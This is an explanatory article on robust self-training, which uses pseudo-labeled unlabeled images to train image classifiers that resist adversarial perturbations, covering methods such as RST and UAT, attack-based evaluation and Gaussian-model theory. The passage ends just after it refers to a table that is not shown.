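# Robust self-training with pseudo-labeled unlabeled images

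## Why robust image classifiers need more data than ordinary ones

Robust self-training trains image classifiers to give the same answer when a picture has been altered by small malicious changes. An ordinary classifier first labels a large pool of unlabeled images. A second network then trains on those images while an algorithm alters each one to provoke mistakes. Two research groups independently introduced the method in 2019 because a classifier that must withstand such changes appears to need many more training images than one that only has to sort ordinary photographs, and labeling images by hand costs money.

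### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list. Anyone who can compute how its output depends on those pixels can usually find a change that makes it return the wrong class, often one too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 99.2% accuracy. When they altered the test digits with a single calculated step, accuracy fell to 6.4%. They allowed each pixel to move by up to 0.3 of its range, which is a visible change, but much smaller changes can cause errors on photographs.

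By convention, experiments on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, usually let an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This limit is called the perturbation radius and is written ε. Because the limit of 8/255 applies to each value separately, it is a limit in the l-infinity norm. Some experiments instead limit the overall length of the change, or l2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares.

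Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, for a fixed radius, is the share it labels correctly no matter how an attacker changes each image within that radius. The attacker may also leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

The standard defense is adversarial training, which puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single optimization problem:

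$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the change to the image. The loss L grows as the network puts less probability on the right class, and 𝔼 is the average over images. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

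Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the radius and computes which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss. It then moves every value a fixed distance α in that direction and pulls anything that has strayed past the limit back inside (the operation Π below), and repeats:

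$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of size 2, then updated the weights as usual on the altered images. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in their experiments. Later work often replaces the loss with TRADES, which adds a penalty for predictions that change within the radius.

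### Good on the training images, poor on new ones

This research often uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labeled training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as dog, deer and frog. SVHN contains photographs of digits, with about 73,000 in the core training set and another 531,000 somewhat easier ones in an extra set. Its size makes SVHN useful for studying the effect of more training data.

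On CIFAR-10, the large network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3%, with a robust accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) points out that the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was near 100% on its own training images. The network is therefore large enough, and the training algorithm good enough, for it to resist the attack on nearly all 50,000 training images, but this resistance does not fully carry over to images it has not seen.

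Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their CIFAR-10 model had about 87% clean accuracy on test images but only 47% robust accuracy, about 50 points below its robust accuracy on training images. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and the gap was small. The difficulty therefore depends on the dataset, and they suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small.

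*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of the field, defines sample complexity as the number of training samples needed to reach a given level of performance, and the sample complexity gap as the difference between the numbers needed for robust and ordinary performance. Schmidt and colleagues looked for this gap by training networks on larger and larger subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and keeping the best result at each size. Reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. The evidence was clearest on SVHN, where ordinary accuracy stopped rising with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, no known method exceeded 50% robust accuracy even against a mild attacker, so there was no plateau to compare, and the claim that more images would help remained a conjecture. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that such a gap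 exists for every learning algorithm in a simplified model of the data.

Past a certain point, further adversarial training makes a classifier more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They used a 10-step PGD attack to measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images throughout an adversarial training run. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on the training images kept falling. Robust accuracy also fell on SVHN, from 61.0% to 54.4%, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Ordinary deep networks rarely behave this way, and practitioners usually train them for as long as they can.

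Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training instead of the last. With it, plain adversarial training matched the robust accuracy reported for TRADES, which uses a more elaborate loss (56.8% against 56.6%). The 56.8% is slightly optimistic because they chose the best point using the test images. If a new method stops early and its baseline does not, some of the apparent gain comes from the stopping. They also tried weight penalties, several ways of distorting or blending the training images, and training with additional unlabeled images. Only the unlabeled images improved on early stopping, and only at the best points in training, since robust accuracy varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

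### Why the attack matters to the score

Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require checking every permitted change to every test image. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack can miss changes that would cause errors, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues stress this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). The bound can be loose. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

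PGD, the usual attack, can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and the loss it maximizes. If a network is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, can make the attack work again.

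MultiTargeted, an attack introduced by Gowal and colleagues, addresses a different weakness. Suppose an image belongs to class 0, and changes within the permitted radius can make the network predict class 2 but not class 1. An attack that raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently highest may move towards class 1 and get stuck at the edge of the permitted region without changing the prediction. MultiTargeted runs a separate attack for each wrong class, so one run always targets class 2. In their one-dimensional example, PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time and MultiTargeted succeeds every time. They proved that MultiTargeted finds the best possible change if the network is linear within the radius. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear there. Their MNIST network was not, and PGD with many restarts worked slightly better on it.

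AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and counts a classifier as failing on an image if any one of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of the networks, including one that fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%.

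All of these attacks have been run on the strongest network from Uesato and colleagues, so they can be compared on a single model. Its robust accuracy was 63.65% under a 20-step iterative version of FGSM (in effect a short PGD run), 61.10% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random restarts, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Croce and Hein later measured 56.03% with AutoAttack. MultiTargeted and AutoAttack are therefore nearly interchangeable on networks like this one, while PGD overestimates robust accuracy. No fixed correction works for PGD because the size of the overestimate varies. On the published TRADES network, robust accuracy was 53.70% under a carefully tuned PGD attack with a far larger budget and 53.07% under MultiTargeted, a gap of 0.63 points compared with 4.80 on the first network.

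Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that robust accuracies from different evaluation protocols cannot easily be compared. One of their networks, trained with extra unlabeled images, scored 71.08% against 20-step PGD and 60.63% against a sequence of stronger attacks drawn from AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. A difference of that size can obscure the gain from a new training method. For some classifiers, one can instead prove a lower limit on robust accuracy that holds against every attack within the radius. This limit, called certified accuracy, tends to be lower than accuracy measured with attacks.

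### Stability without labels

Self-training, one of the oldest ways of learning from unlabeled data, can provide the additional training data that robust classifiers need without most of the labeling. A classifier called the teacher trains on the labeled images and predicts a class for each unlabeled one. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. A new classifier, the student, then trains on both sets and treats the pseudo-labels as true labels.

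Results on CIFAR-10 suggest why unlabeled images might suit robustness training especially well. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of the unaltered test images and 54.2% of the attacked ones. The 41.5-point difference comes from images that it classified correctly until they were attacked, so most of its errors under attack come from unstable predictions. Uesato and colleagues take this as a sign that training has to improve stability. One can test whether a prediction is stable around any image, even without knowing the image's class.

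A network can learn to keep its prediction stable under small changes to an image without using the image's true label. An ordinary classifier is already accurate (about 96% on CIFAR-10's test images), so its predictions can replace the missing labels. These predicted labels matter because stability alone doesn't make a network useful, since a network that assigns every image to the same class is also stable.

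Four groups published versions of this idea in May and June 2019. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) called theirs robust self-training (RST) in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind called theirs unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). Both groups used the full CIFAR-10 training set and added new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Najafi and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues worked mainly by hiding some of the labels in existing datasets, and added no new images to CIFAR-10.

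## The training procedure and its losses

In robust self-training, the student trains with a robust loss because it has to withstand attacks. The teacher only labels unaltered images, so it trains with a standard loss. Adversarial training would make its pseudo-labels worse, since it usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Robust self-training step by step

Carmon and colleagues start with n labeled images x with labels y, and ñ unlabeled images x̃. They then proceed as follows:

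1. Train the teacher on the labeled images alone, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class.
2. Run the teacher once over the unlabeled images and record the most probable class for each as its pseudo-label ỹ. The pseudo-labels never change after this.
3. Train the student on both sets with a robust loss, multiplying the loss on the pseudo-labeled images by a weight w.

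If $R_i$ is the robust loss on the i-th labeled image and $\tilde R_j$ is the robust loss on the j-th pseudo-labeled one, the student's weights θ minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \;+\; w \sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n} \tilde R_j$$

A weight below 1 makes each labeled image count for more than each pseudo-labeled one. This can help because human labels are usually more accurate and the labeled images may be more similar to the test images.

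For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version, for both the teacher and the student. The teacher trained for 200 passes over the 50,000 labeled images and reached 96.0% clean accuracy on the test set. It then labeled 500,000 images selected from 80 Million Tiny Images. The student trained on batches of 128 labeled and 128 pseudo-labeled images. Since there were ten times as many pseudo-labeled images, splitting the batches equally had the same effect as setting w to 0.1. Over 39,000 updates, the student trained on each labeled image about 100 times and each pseudo-labeled image about ten times.

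Every update includes a ten-step attack on each image in the batch, and each step requires a pass forward and backward through the network. Training the student took 28 hours on four graphics processors. Carmon and colleagues stopped at 39,000 updates because training required so much computation. They expected longer training to help, though probably not dramatically.

The extra images do not provide robustness by themselves. When Carmon and colleagues trained a student on the same 550,000 images with an ordinary loss, its robust accuracy was 0% under a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts. They had tuned the attack against their own robust network.

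### The TRADES loss

For the robust loss in step 3, Carmon and colleagues chose TRADES:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The other term compares the network's class probabilities for the unaltered image x with those for an altered version x′. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

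$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy, and Carmon and colleagues kept the value of 6 from earlier work on TRADES. To find x′, they took ten PGD steps of size 0.007 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) within the radius of 8/255, each in a direction that increased the divergence. For certified accuracy, they replaced this attack with random noise.

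The method's original paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), explains why the loss needs an adjustable weight. In a constructed example, the classifier with the fewest errors on unaltered inputs has a large robust error, while one that labels every input positive has the lowest robust error but many errors on unaltered inputs. The paper reverses the order of the two predictions in the KL term shown here, but Carmon and colleagues noticed that its published code does not.

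Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on an unaltered image and (0.6, 0.4) on the attacked version. If the first class is the right one, the parts of the loss are

$$-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105, \qquad 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.226$$

and the total is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226, or about 1.46. The network still classifies the attacked image correctly, yet more than nine tenths of the loss comes from the change in its prediction.

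Now suppose the teacher gave this image the wrong pseudo-label. The cross-entropy rises from 0.105 to −log 0.1, or 2.303. The KL term stays at 0.226 because it compares the network's two predictions and does not use the label. The attack also stays the same because it is designed only to increase the KL term. Training on this image therefore pushes the student towards the wrong class, but still pushes it to keep its prediction stable.

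The KL term may work less well on datasets with many more classes than CIFAR-10, which has ten. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a different penalty for large-scale tasks, points out that the term sums contributions from every class. When there are many classes, the improbable ones can dominate the sum, making the penalty most sensitive to classes that hardly matter to the prediction.

### Splitting the risk into accuracy and smoothness

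Uesato and colleagues reached a similar procedure by asking which part of the robust error depends on labels. If an attack makes a network f misclassify an image, then either the network was already wrong about the unaltered image or its prediction changed. Writing 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, this means

$$\mathbf 1[f(x')\ne y]\;\le\;\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y]+\mathbf 1[f(x')\ne f(x)]$$

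Taking the worst permitted x′ for each image and averaging over images gives a bound on the adversarial risk, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y]}_{\text{classification}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb E\max_{x'}\mathbf 1[f(x')\ne f(x)]}_{\text{smoothness}}$$

The true label y appears only in the classification term, so training on unlabeled images can reduce the smoothness term. The bound counts an image twice if the network misclassifies it and an attacker can also change the prediction. It exceeds the true risk only by the share of such images, so it is fairly tight for an accurate network.

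Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, proved a related bound in which labels are needed only for ordinary learning. They replaced the classification term with the error on the labeled training images plus a standard allowance for overfitting, which shrinks as the number of labeled images grows. But their smoothness term is still an average over every image the network might encounter, so the theorem does not specify how many unlabeled images are enough.

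A network cannot learn directly from these error counts, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the counts unchanged. Uesato and colleagues therefore replaced the smoothness term with losses that vary gradually with the weights, producing three versions of unsupervised adversarial training.

UAT-OT, short for "online targets", uses the network's own current prediction as the target:

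$$\mathcal L^{OT}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\max_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here θ̂ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as constant, so the loss can directly move the prediction on the attacked image toward the prediction on the unaltered one, but not the reverse. UAT-OT has no teacher or pseudo-labels. Its unlabeled images contribute only the KL term, whereas in RST they also contribute a cross-entropy term. For labeled images, UAT-OT uses standard adversarial training instead of TRADES.

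UAT-FT, short for "fixed targets", trains a teacher and records its pseudo-labels ŷ(x), exactly as RST does. It then applies standard adversarial training to all the images:

$$\mathcal L^{FT}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\max_{x'}\big[-\log p_\theta(\hat y(x)\mid x')\big]$$

UAT-FT differs from RST only in the student's loss. RST compares the pseudo-label with the prediction on the unaltered image and adds the KL term, while UAT-FT compares the pseudo-label with the prediction on the attacked image and has no KL term. In UAT-FT, a wrong pseudo-label therefore misdirects the attack as well as the student's training, because the attack is designed to move the prediction away from that label.

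UAT++ adds the two losses, giving the KL term a weight of 5. Its loss resembles RST's, except that the cross-entropy is computed on the attacked image. The table gives each method's loss on one unlabeled image with a correct pseudo-label, using the probabilities from the two-class example and the same attacked image for every method.

| Method | Loss on an unlabeled image | Value in the example |
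|---|---|---|
| RST | Cross-entropy on the unaltered image + 6 × KL | 1.46 |
| UAT-OT | 5 × KL, with no pseudo-label | 1.13 |
| UAT-FT | Cross-entropy on the attacked image | 0.51 |
| UAT++ | Cross-entropy on the attacked image + 5 × KL | 1.64 |

In UAT-OT, PGD cannot maximize the KL divergence starting from the unaltered image, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. And if a random starting point happens to make the network more confident in its answer, increasing the divergence makes it more confident still. Uesato and colleagues got better results by attacking the network's most probable class instead, while keeping the KL divergence as the training loss. In UAT++, they reused the attacked image from the cross-entropy term, which saves computation.

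To compare the three versions, Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated another 32,000 training images as unlabeled. Under a 20-step iterative FGSM attack, adversarial training on the labeled images alone reached 32.5% robust accuracy. UAT-OT added 12.9 points, UAT-FT did significantly better than UAT-OT, and UAT++ had the highest accuracy at 54.1%. On SVHN, UAT-OT and UAT-FT performed about equally well. Uesato and colleagues also noticed that the KL term limits overfitting. By the end of training, UAT-FT had nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images, while UAT-OT and UAT++ stayed below 80%.

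No comparison settles whether the RST loss or the UAT++ loss is better. The two groups' networks had similar robust accuracy but differed in size, batch size and choice of unlabeled images. Carmon and colleagues concluded that they could not tell what effect each loss had.

### Why fixed pseudo-labels matter

Because the smoothness term needs no labels, the unlabeled images might not need pseudo-labels. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), an established way to improve ordinary accuracy with unlabeled images, works without them. It penalizes changes in the prediction around each unlabeled image and never assigns the image a class. Carmon and colleagues adapted VAT by applying only the KL term of TRADES to their 500,000 unlabeled images, with the same ten-step attack and network as in RST.

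The adapted method reached 56.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 62.5% for RST. The published TRADES network, which used no unlabeled images, scored 55.4%. Pseudo-labels therefore accounted for most of the benefit of the extra images. Clean accuracy was also lower without pseudo-labels, at 83.2% compared with 89.7%.

Carmon and colleagues offer two possible explanations. First, the teacher's pseudo-labels are quite accurate, so they provide useful class information that the KL term cannot. Second, a network in adversarial training never becomes very accurate on unaltered images, so its own predictions are a poor guide for the rest of training. The ordinary teacher is more accurate on these images, and its predictions stay accurate because they are fixed at the start.

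VAT often includes an entropy term, which rewards confident predictions on unlabeled images to stop the network from giving every class the same probability. Carmon and colleagues tested this term on a smaller network, a Wide ResNet 40-2. As they increased the term's weight from zero to the highest setting, robust accuracy fell steadily from 53.6% to 15.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 19.1%. A network that confidently put every unlabeled image in the same class would minimize both the KL term and the entropy term, so neither can replace information about the right class.

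In the two-class example, training can remove the KL penalty by raising the attacked prediction from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), lowering the unaltered prediction to (0.6, 0.4), or moving both to (0.5, 0.5). The entropy term is supposed to prevent the third outcome, which Uesato and colleagues saw when they used no pseudo-labels and let the update change the unaltered prediction. The network learned to predict equal probabilities for all the unlabeled images. It had high accuracy on its training data but was close to random guessing on test images, even without an attack. Either fixed pseudo-labels or the constant copy of the weights in UAT-OT prevented this collapse.

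The collapse does not always happen. Carmon and colleagues' adapted VAT had neither safeguard and still reached 83.2% clean accuracy. Treating the unaltered prediction as constant in their smaller network did not change the final performance. Uesato and colleagues say that they examined their own observation less carefully than their main results and that it may be specific to their setup.

The strength of the attack also matters. VAT normally finds each perturbation in a single step, which is enough to improve ordinary accuracy. UAT-OT differed from a one-step version of VAT mainly in using ten steps. It outperformed that version by 6.4 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels and by 1.6 points in a similar experiment on SVHN.

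### Labels that change during training

Zhai and colleagues also used the network's current predictions, but at every update their method takes the most probable class for each unlabeled image, treats it as the true label and runs standard adversarial training against it. The total loss is the adversarial loss on the labeled images plus λ times the adversarial loss on the unlabeled ones. The method resembles UAT-FT, except that the labels come from the student and can change at any update. Training had trouble converging when λ was above 0.5.

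They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labeled images and the other 40,000 training images as unlabeled data. With λ at 0.3, robust accuracy under seven steps of PGD rose from 37.5% to 42.5%, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with all 50,000 labels. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 73.8% to 73.4%. Among the test images that the network classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under attack rose from 50.8% to 57.9%, close to the 58.5% reached with all the labels. The unlabeled images thus made the network's predictions more stable, as the bound suggests, but not more accurate.

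Training with only one attack step on both labeled and unlabeled images increased clean accuracy to 78.6% but reduced robust accuracy to 2.3%. One-step VAT did much better in experiments by Uesato and colleagues, perhaps because they still used a stronger attack on the labeled images.

Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, avoid committing to a single class. Their attacker has no fixed radius for each image but pays a cost that grows with the size of the change. For an unlabeled image, they compute the loss φ under this attack once for every possible class, as if that class were the true one, and combine the K results into a "soft minimum":

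$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} e^{\kappa\,\phi(x,y)}\Big)$$

When κ is negative, classes with a low adversarial loss influence training most, because each class is weighted in proportion to $e^{\kappa\phi}$. Suppose there are two classes, with losses of 0.511 and 2.303. With κ = −1, they receive weights of about 86% and 14%, which act as a soft label. With κ = −10, almost all the weight goes to the class with the lower loss, as with an ordinary pseudo-label. Soft labels preserve some uncertainty, which is meant to keep the network from overfitting to its own early mistakes.

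Najafi and colleagues also allow κ to be positive, which gives more weight to the classes with the highest loss. In their theory, this pessimistic setting is useful when the chosen type of network is poorly suited to the data and its guesses are unreliable. In experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, their method outperformed both ordinary pseudo-labeling and a supervised version of the same training. It did better than VAT on SVHN and about as well as VAT on the other two datasets.

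### Weakly supervised contrastive adversarial training

More recent work has changed both the attack and the source of the pseudo-labels. In *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) start from the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small change to the image can destroy. They argue that the usual attack disrupts only some of these patterns, so the student can keep using the rest.

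The WSCAT method keeps the cross-entropy and KL terms of RST and adds a contrastive term, which compares the network's internal representation of the attacked image with its representations of the other images in the batch. The contrastive term grows as the attacked image becomes less similar to the images that the network currently assigns to the same class. The attack perturbs the image to increase both this term and the KL divergence, and the student trains to reduce them.

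WSCAT also gets its pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method that learns from both labeled and unlabeled images. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Mean Teacher reached 88.0% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training. To separate the effects of the two changes, Zhang and colleagues also ran WSCAT with pseudo-labels from an ordinary teacher, as in RST. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet32-100 contains images from 100 ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

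| Dataset | Labeled and unlabeled images | RST | WSCAT, ordinary teacher | WSCAT, Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 and 46,000 | 42.94% | 48.00% | 52.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 and 40,000 | 16.56% | 18.70% | 21.87% |
| ImageNet32-100 | 10,000 and 116,100 | 3.68% | 4.61% | 7.27% |

On CIFAR-10, WSCAT scored 9.3 points higher than RST. With an ordinary teacher, the gain was about 5.1 points, and the better pseudo-labels added the other 4.2. On the two harder datasets, better pseudo-labels accounted for most of the gain. RST could also use these pseudo-labels, and Carmon and colleagues had already suggested semi-supervised teachers for cases with few labels.

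The contrastive term may also matter less when labels are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues compared WSCAT with TRADES using only labeled CIFAR-10 images and the same Wide ResNet 28-10 network. With 4,000 labels, robust accuracy under FGSM was 36.1% for WSCAT and 30.2% for TRADES. With the full training set, it was 61.4% for WSCAT and 60.9% for TRADES.

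## Why unlabeled images can replace labeled ones: the Gaussian model

Nobody can calculate how many images a deep network needs to become robust, but the calculation takes only a few lines in a simplified model of the data. Schmidt and colleagues used this model to prove that robustness can require more samples. Four groups proposed training on unlabeled images in 2019, and three of them used the same model to prove that the additional samples don't need labels.

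### Two overlapping clouds of points

In the Gaussian model, an "image" x is a list of d numbers and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Points of class +1 scatter around an unknown vector μ, and points of class −1 scatter around −μ:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

The noise z is independent in each coordinate, and σ sets its size. The vector μ has length √d, so its typical coordinate has size about 1. If σ is much larger than 1, a single coordinate carries almost no information about the class, but thousands together can identify it reliably.

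A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. The best weights are μ itself. A simple way to estimate μ from n labeled points is to multiply each point by its label and take the average:

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

Multiplying each example by its label flips the −1 cloud onto the +1 cloud, so every term equals μ plus noise. Averaging the n terms leaves μ unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n.

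The strongest attack within radius ε is also easy to find. It moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts, which lowers the score of the right class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖θ‖₁. Carmon and colleagues give both error rates in closed form:

$$\text{clean error} = Q(m), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q(m-a), \qquad m=\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|},\quad a=\frac{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

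Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. It is 50% at z = 0, 16% at z = 1 and about 0.1% at z = 3.1. The margin m measures how well the weights line up with μ, and a is how much the attack reduces m.

Errors in the weights matter much more under attack. Random noise in an input raises the score through some coordinates and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels. An attacker changes every coordinate so that the effects on the score all go in the same direction, including at coordinates where the weight is mostly estimation error.

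### The number of labels that robustness requires

Carmon and colleagues set σ to (n₀d)^¼, which makes n₀ the number of labels needed for a classifier with useful clean accuracy. For large d, the margin of the averaging classifier is then roughly √(n/n₀), while the attack takes away at most ε(d/n₀)^¼. The margin is larger once

$$n \;>\; n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

They prove that n₀ labels keep the average clean error below one third, and that four times the number on the right is enough to keep the robust error at or below 0.1%. The proof requires ε²√(d/n₀) to exceed an unspecified constant. For a fixed radius and n₀, the number of labels needed for robustness therefore grows with the square root of the dimension, while the number needed for clean accuracy stays the same.

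A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this cost. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound for every learning algorithm, including nonlinear ones with unlimited computing power. In the notation used here, if μ is drawn at random and

$$n \;\le\; \frac{n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d}$$

then the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class has a robust error of ½, so these samples are practically worthless for robustness. The two results differ by a constant and a factor of log d.

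The proof describes an attack that works on every classifier, even if the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. Let z̄ be the best estimate of μ after n labeled points. If n is small compared with σ², the samples are mostly noise and every coordinate of z̄ is close to zero. Once all the coordinates are smaller than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z̄ from every point of class +1 and add it to every point of class −1. Given only the training data, both classes then appear to come from the same distribution centered on zero, so no classifier can beat guessing.

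### Self-training with one label

Self-training in this model uses the averaging rule twice. The labeled points give a teacher θ̂ₙ, the teacher assigns each unlabeled point x̃ᵢ a pseudo-label ỹᵢ, and the student is the average of the ỹᵢx̃ᵢ. Carmon and colleagues proved that, with n₀ labels, the student's average robust error is at most 0.1% if the number of unlabeled points satisfies

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\, n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

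This is the same expression as for true labels, with 288 in place of 4. Self-training therefore needs more data points by a constant factor, but only as many labels as clean accuracy requires.

To see why wrong pseudo-labels do so little damage, write the student as

$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \gamma\mu + \frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i\,\sigma z_i$$

where γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. A wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ instead of μ and cancels one correct one. If the teacher is right about two thirds of the points, γ is about one third however many points there are. The errors shrink the signal by a fixed factor, while the noise keeps falling as the number of points grows. Since multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, the shrinkage only makes the remaining noise relatively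 larger.

The noise term needs care because a pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own point. The proof therefore rotates the coordinates so that the first axis points along the teacher's weights. The pseudo-label depends only on the noise along that axis, so the noise along the other d − 1 axes averages out as usual. The large constant comes mainly from assuming only that γ is at least 1/6, which multiplies the required number of points by 36. A loose bound on the noise doubles that number.

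Uesato and colleagues proved a similar theorem for UAT-FT, their method with fixed pseudo-labels. One labeled point and a constant times ε²√d unlabeled points give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. Their condition on the noise is much stricter, with σ at most d^¼/32. At d = 10,000 this means σ ≤ 0.31, and a classifier built from one label would already be robust at ε = 0.25 without unlabeled data. The theorem is therefore informative only about how the number of unlabeled points needed grows in much higher dimensions.

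### A worked example

Let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of μ equal 1, and take σ = 10 and ε = 0.25. These values correspond to n₀ = 1. With perfect knowledge of μ, the margin would be 10 and the attack would reduce it by 2.5, so both error rates would be practically zero.

A teacher built from one labeled point has weights 1 + 10z, which are nearly all noise. The squared weights sum to about 10,000 × (1 + 100), so the weight vector has length about 1,005. The margin is 10,000/(10 × 1,005), or 0.995. The absolute weights average about 8.02, so the attack reduces the margin by 0.25 × 80,200/(10 × 1,005), or about 1.995, to about −1.00. The clean error is Q(0.995), or 16%, and the robust error is Q(−1.00), or 84%.

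This teacher labels 84% of new points correctly, so γ is about 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. With 100 pseudo-labeled points, each of the student's weights is about 0.68 plus noise of size 10/√100 = 1. The signal is about two thirds the size of the noise in the student's weights, up from a tenth in the teacher's. The table repeats the calculation for 10 and 100 points, with every random quantity set to its expected value.

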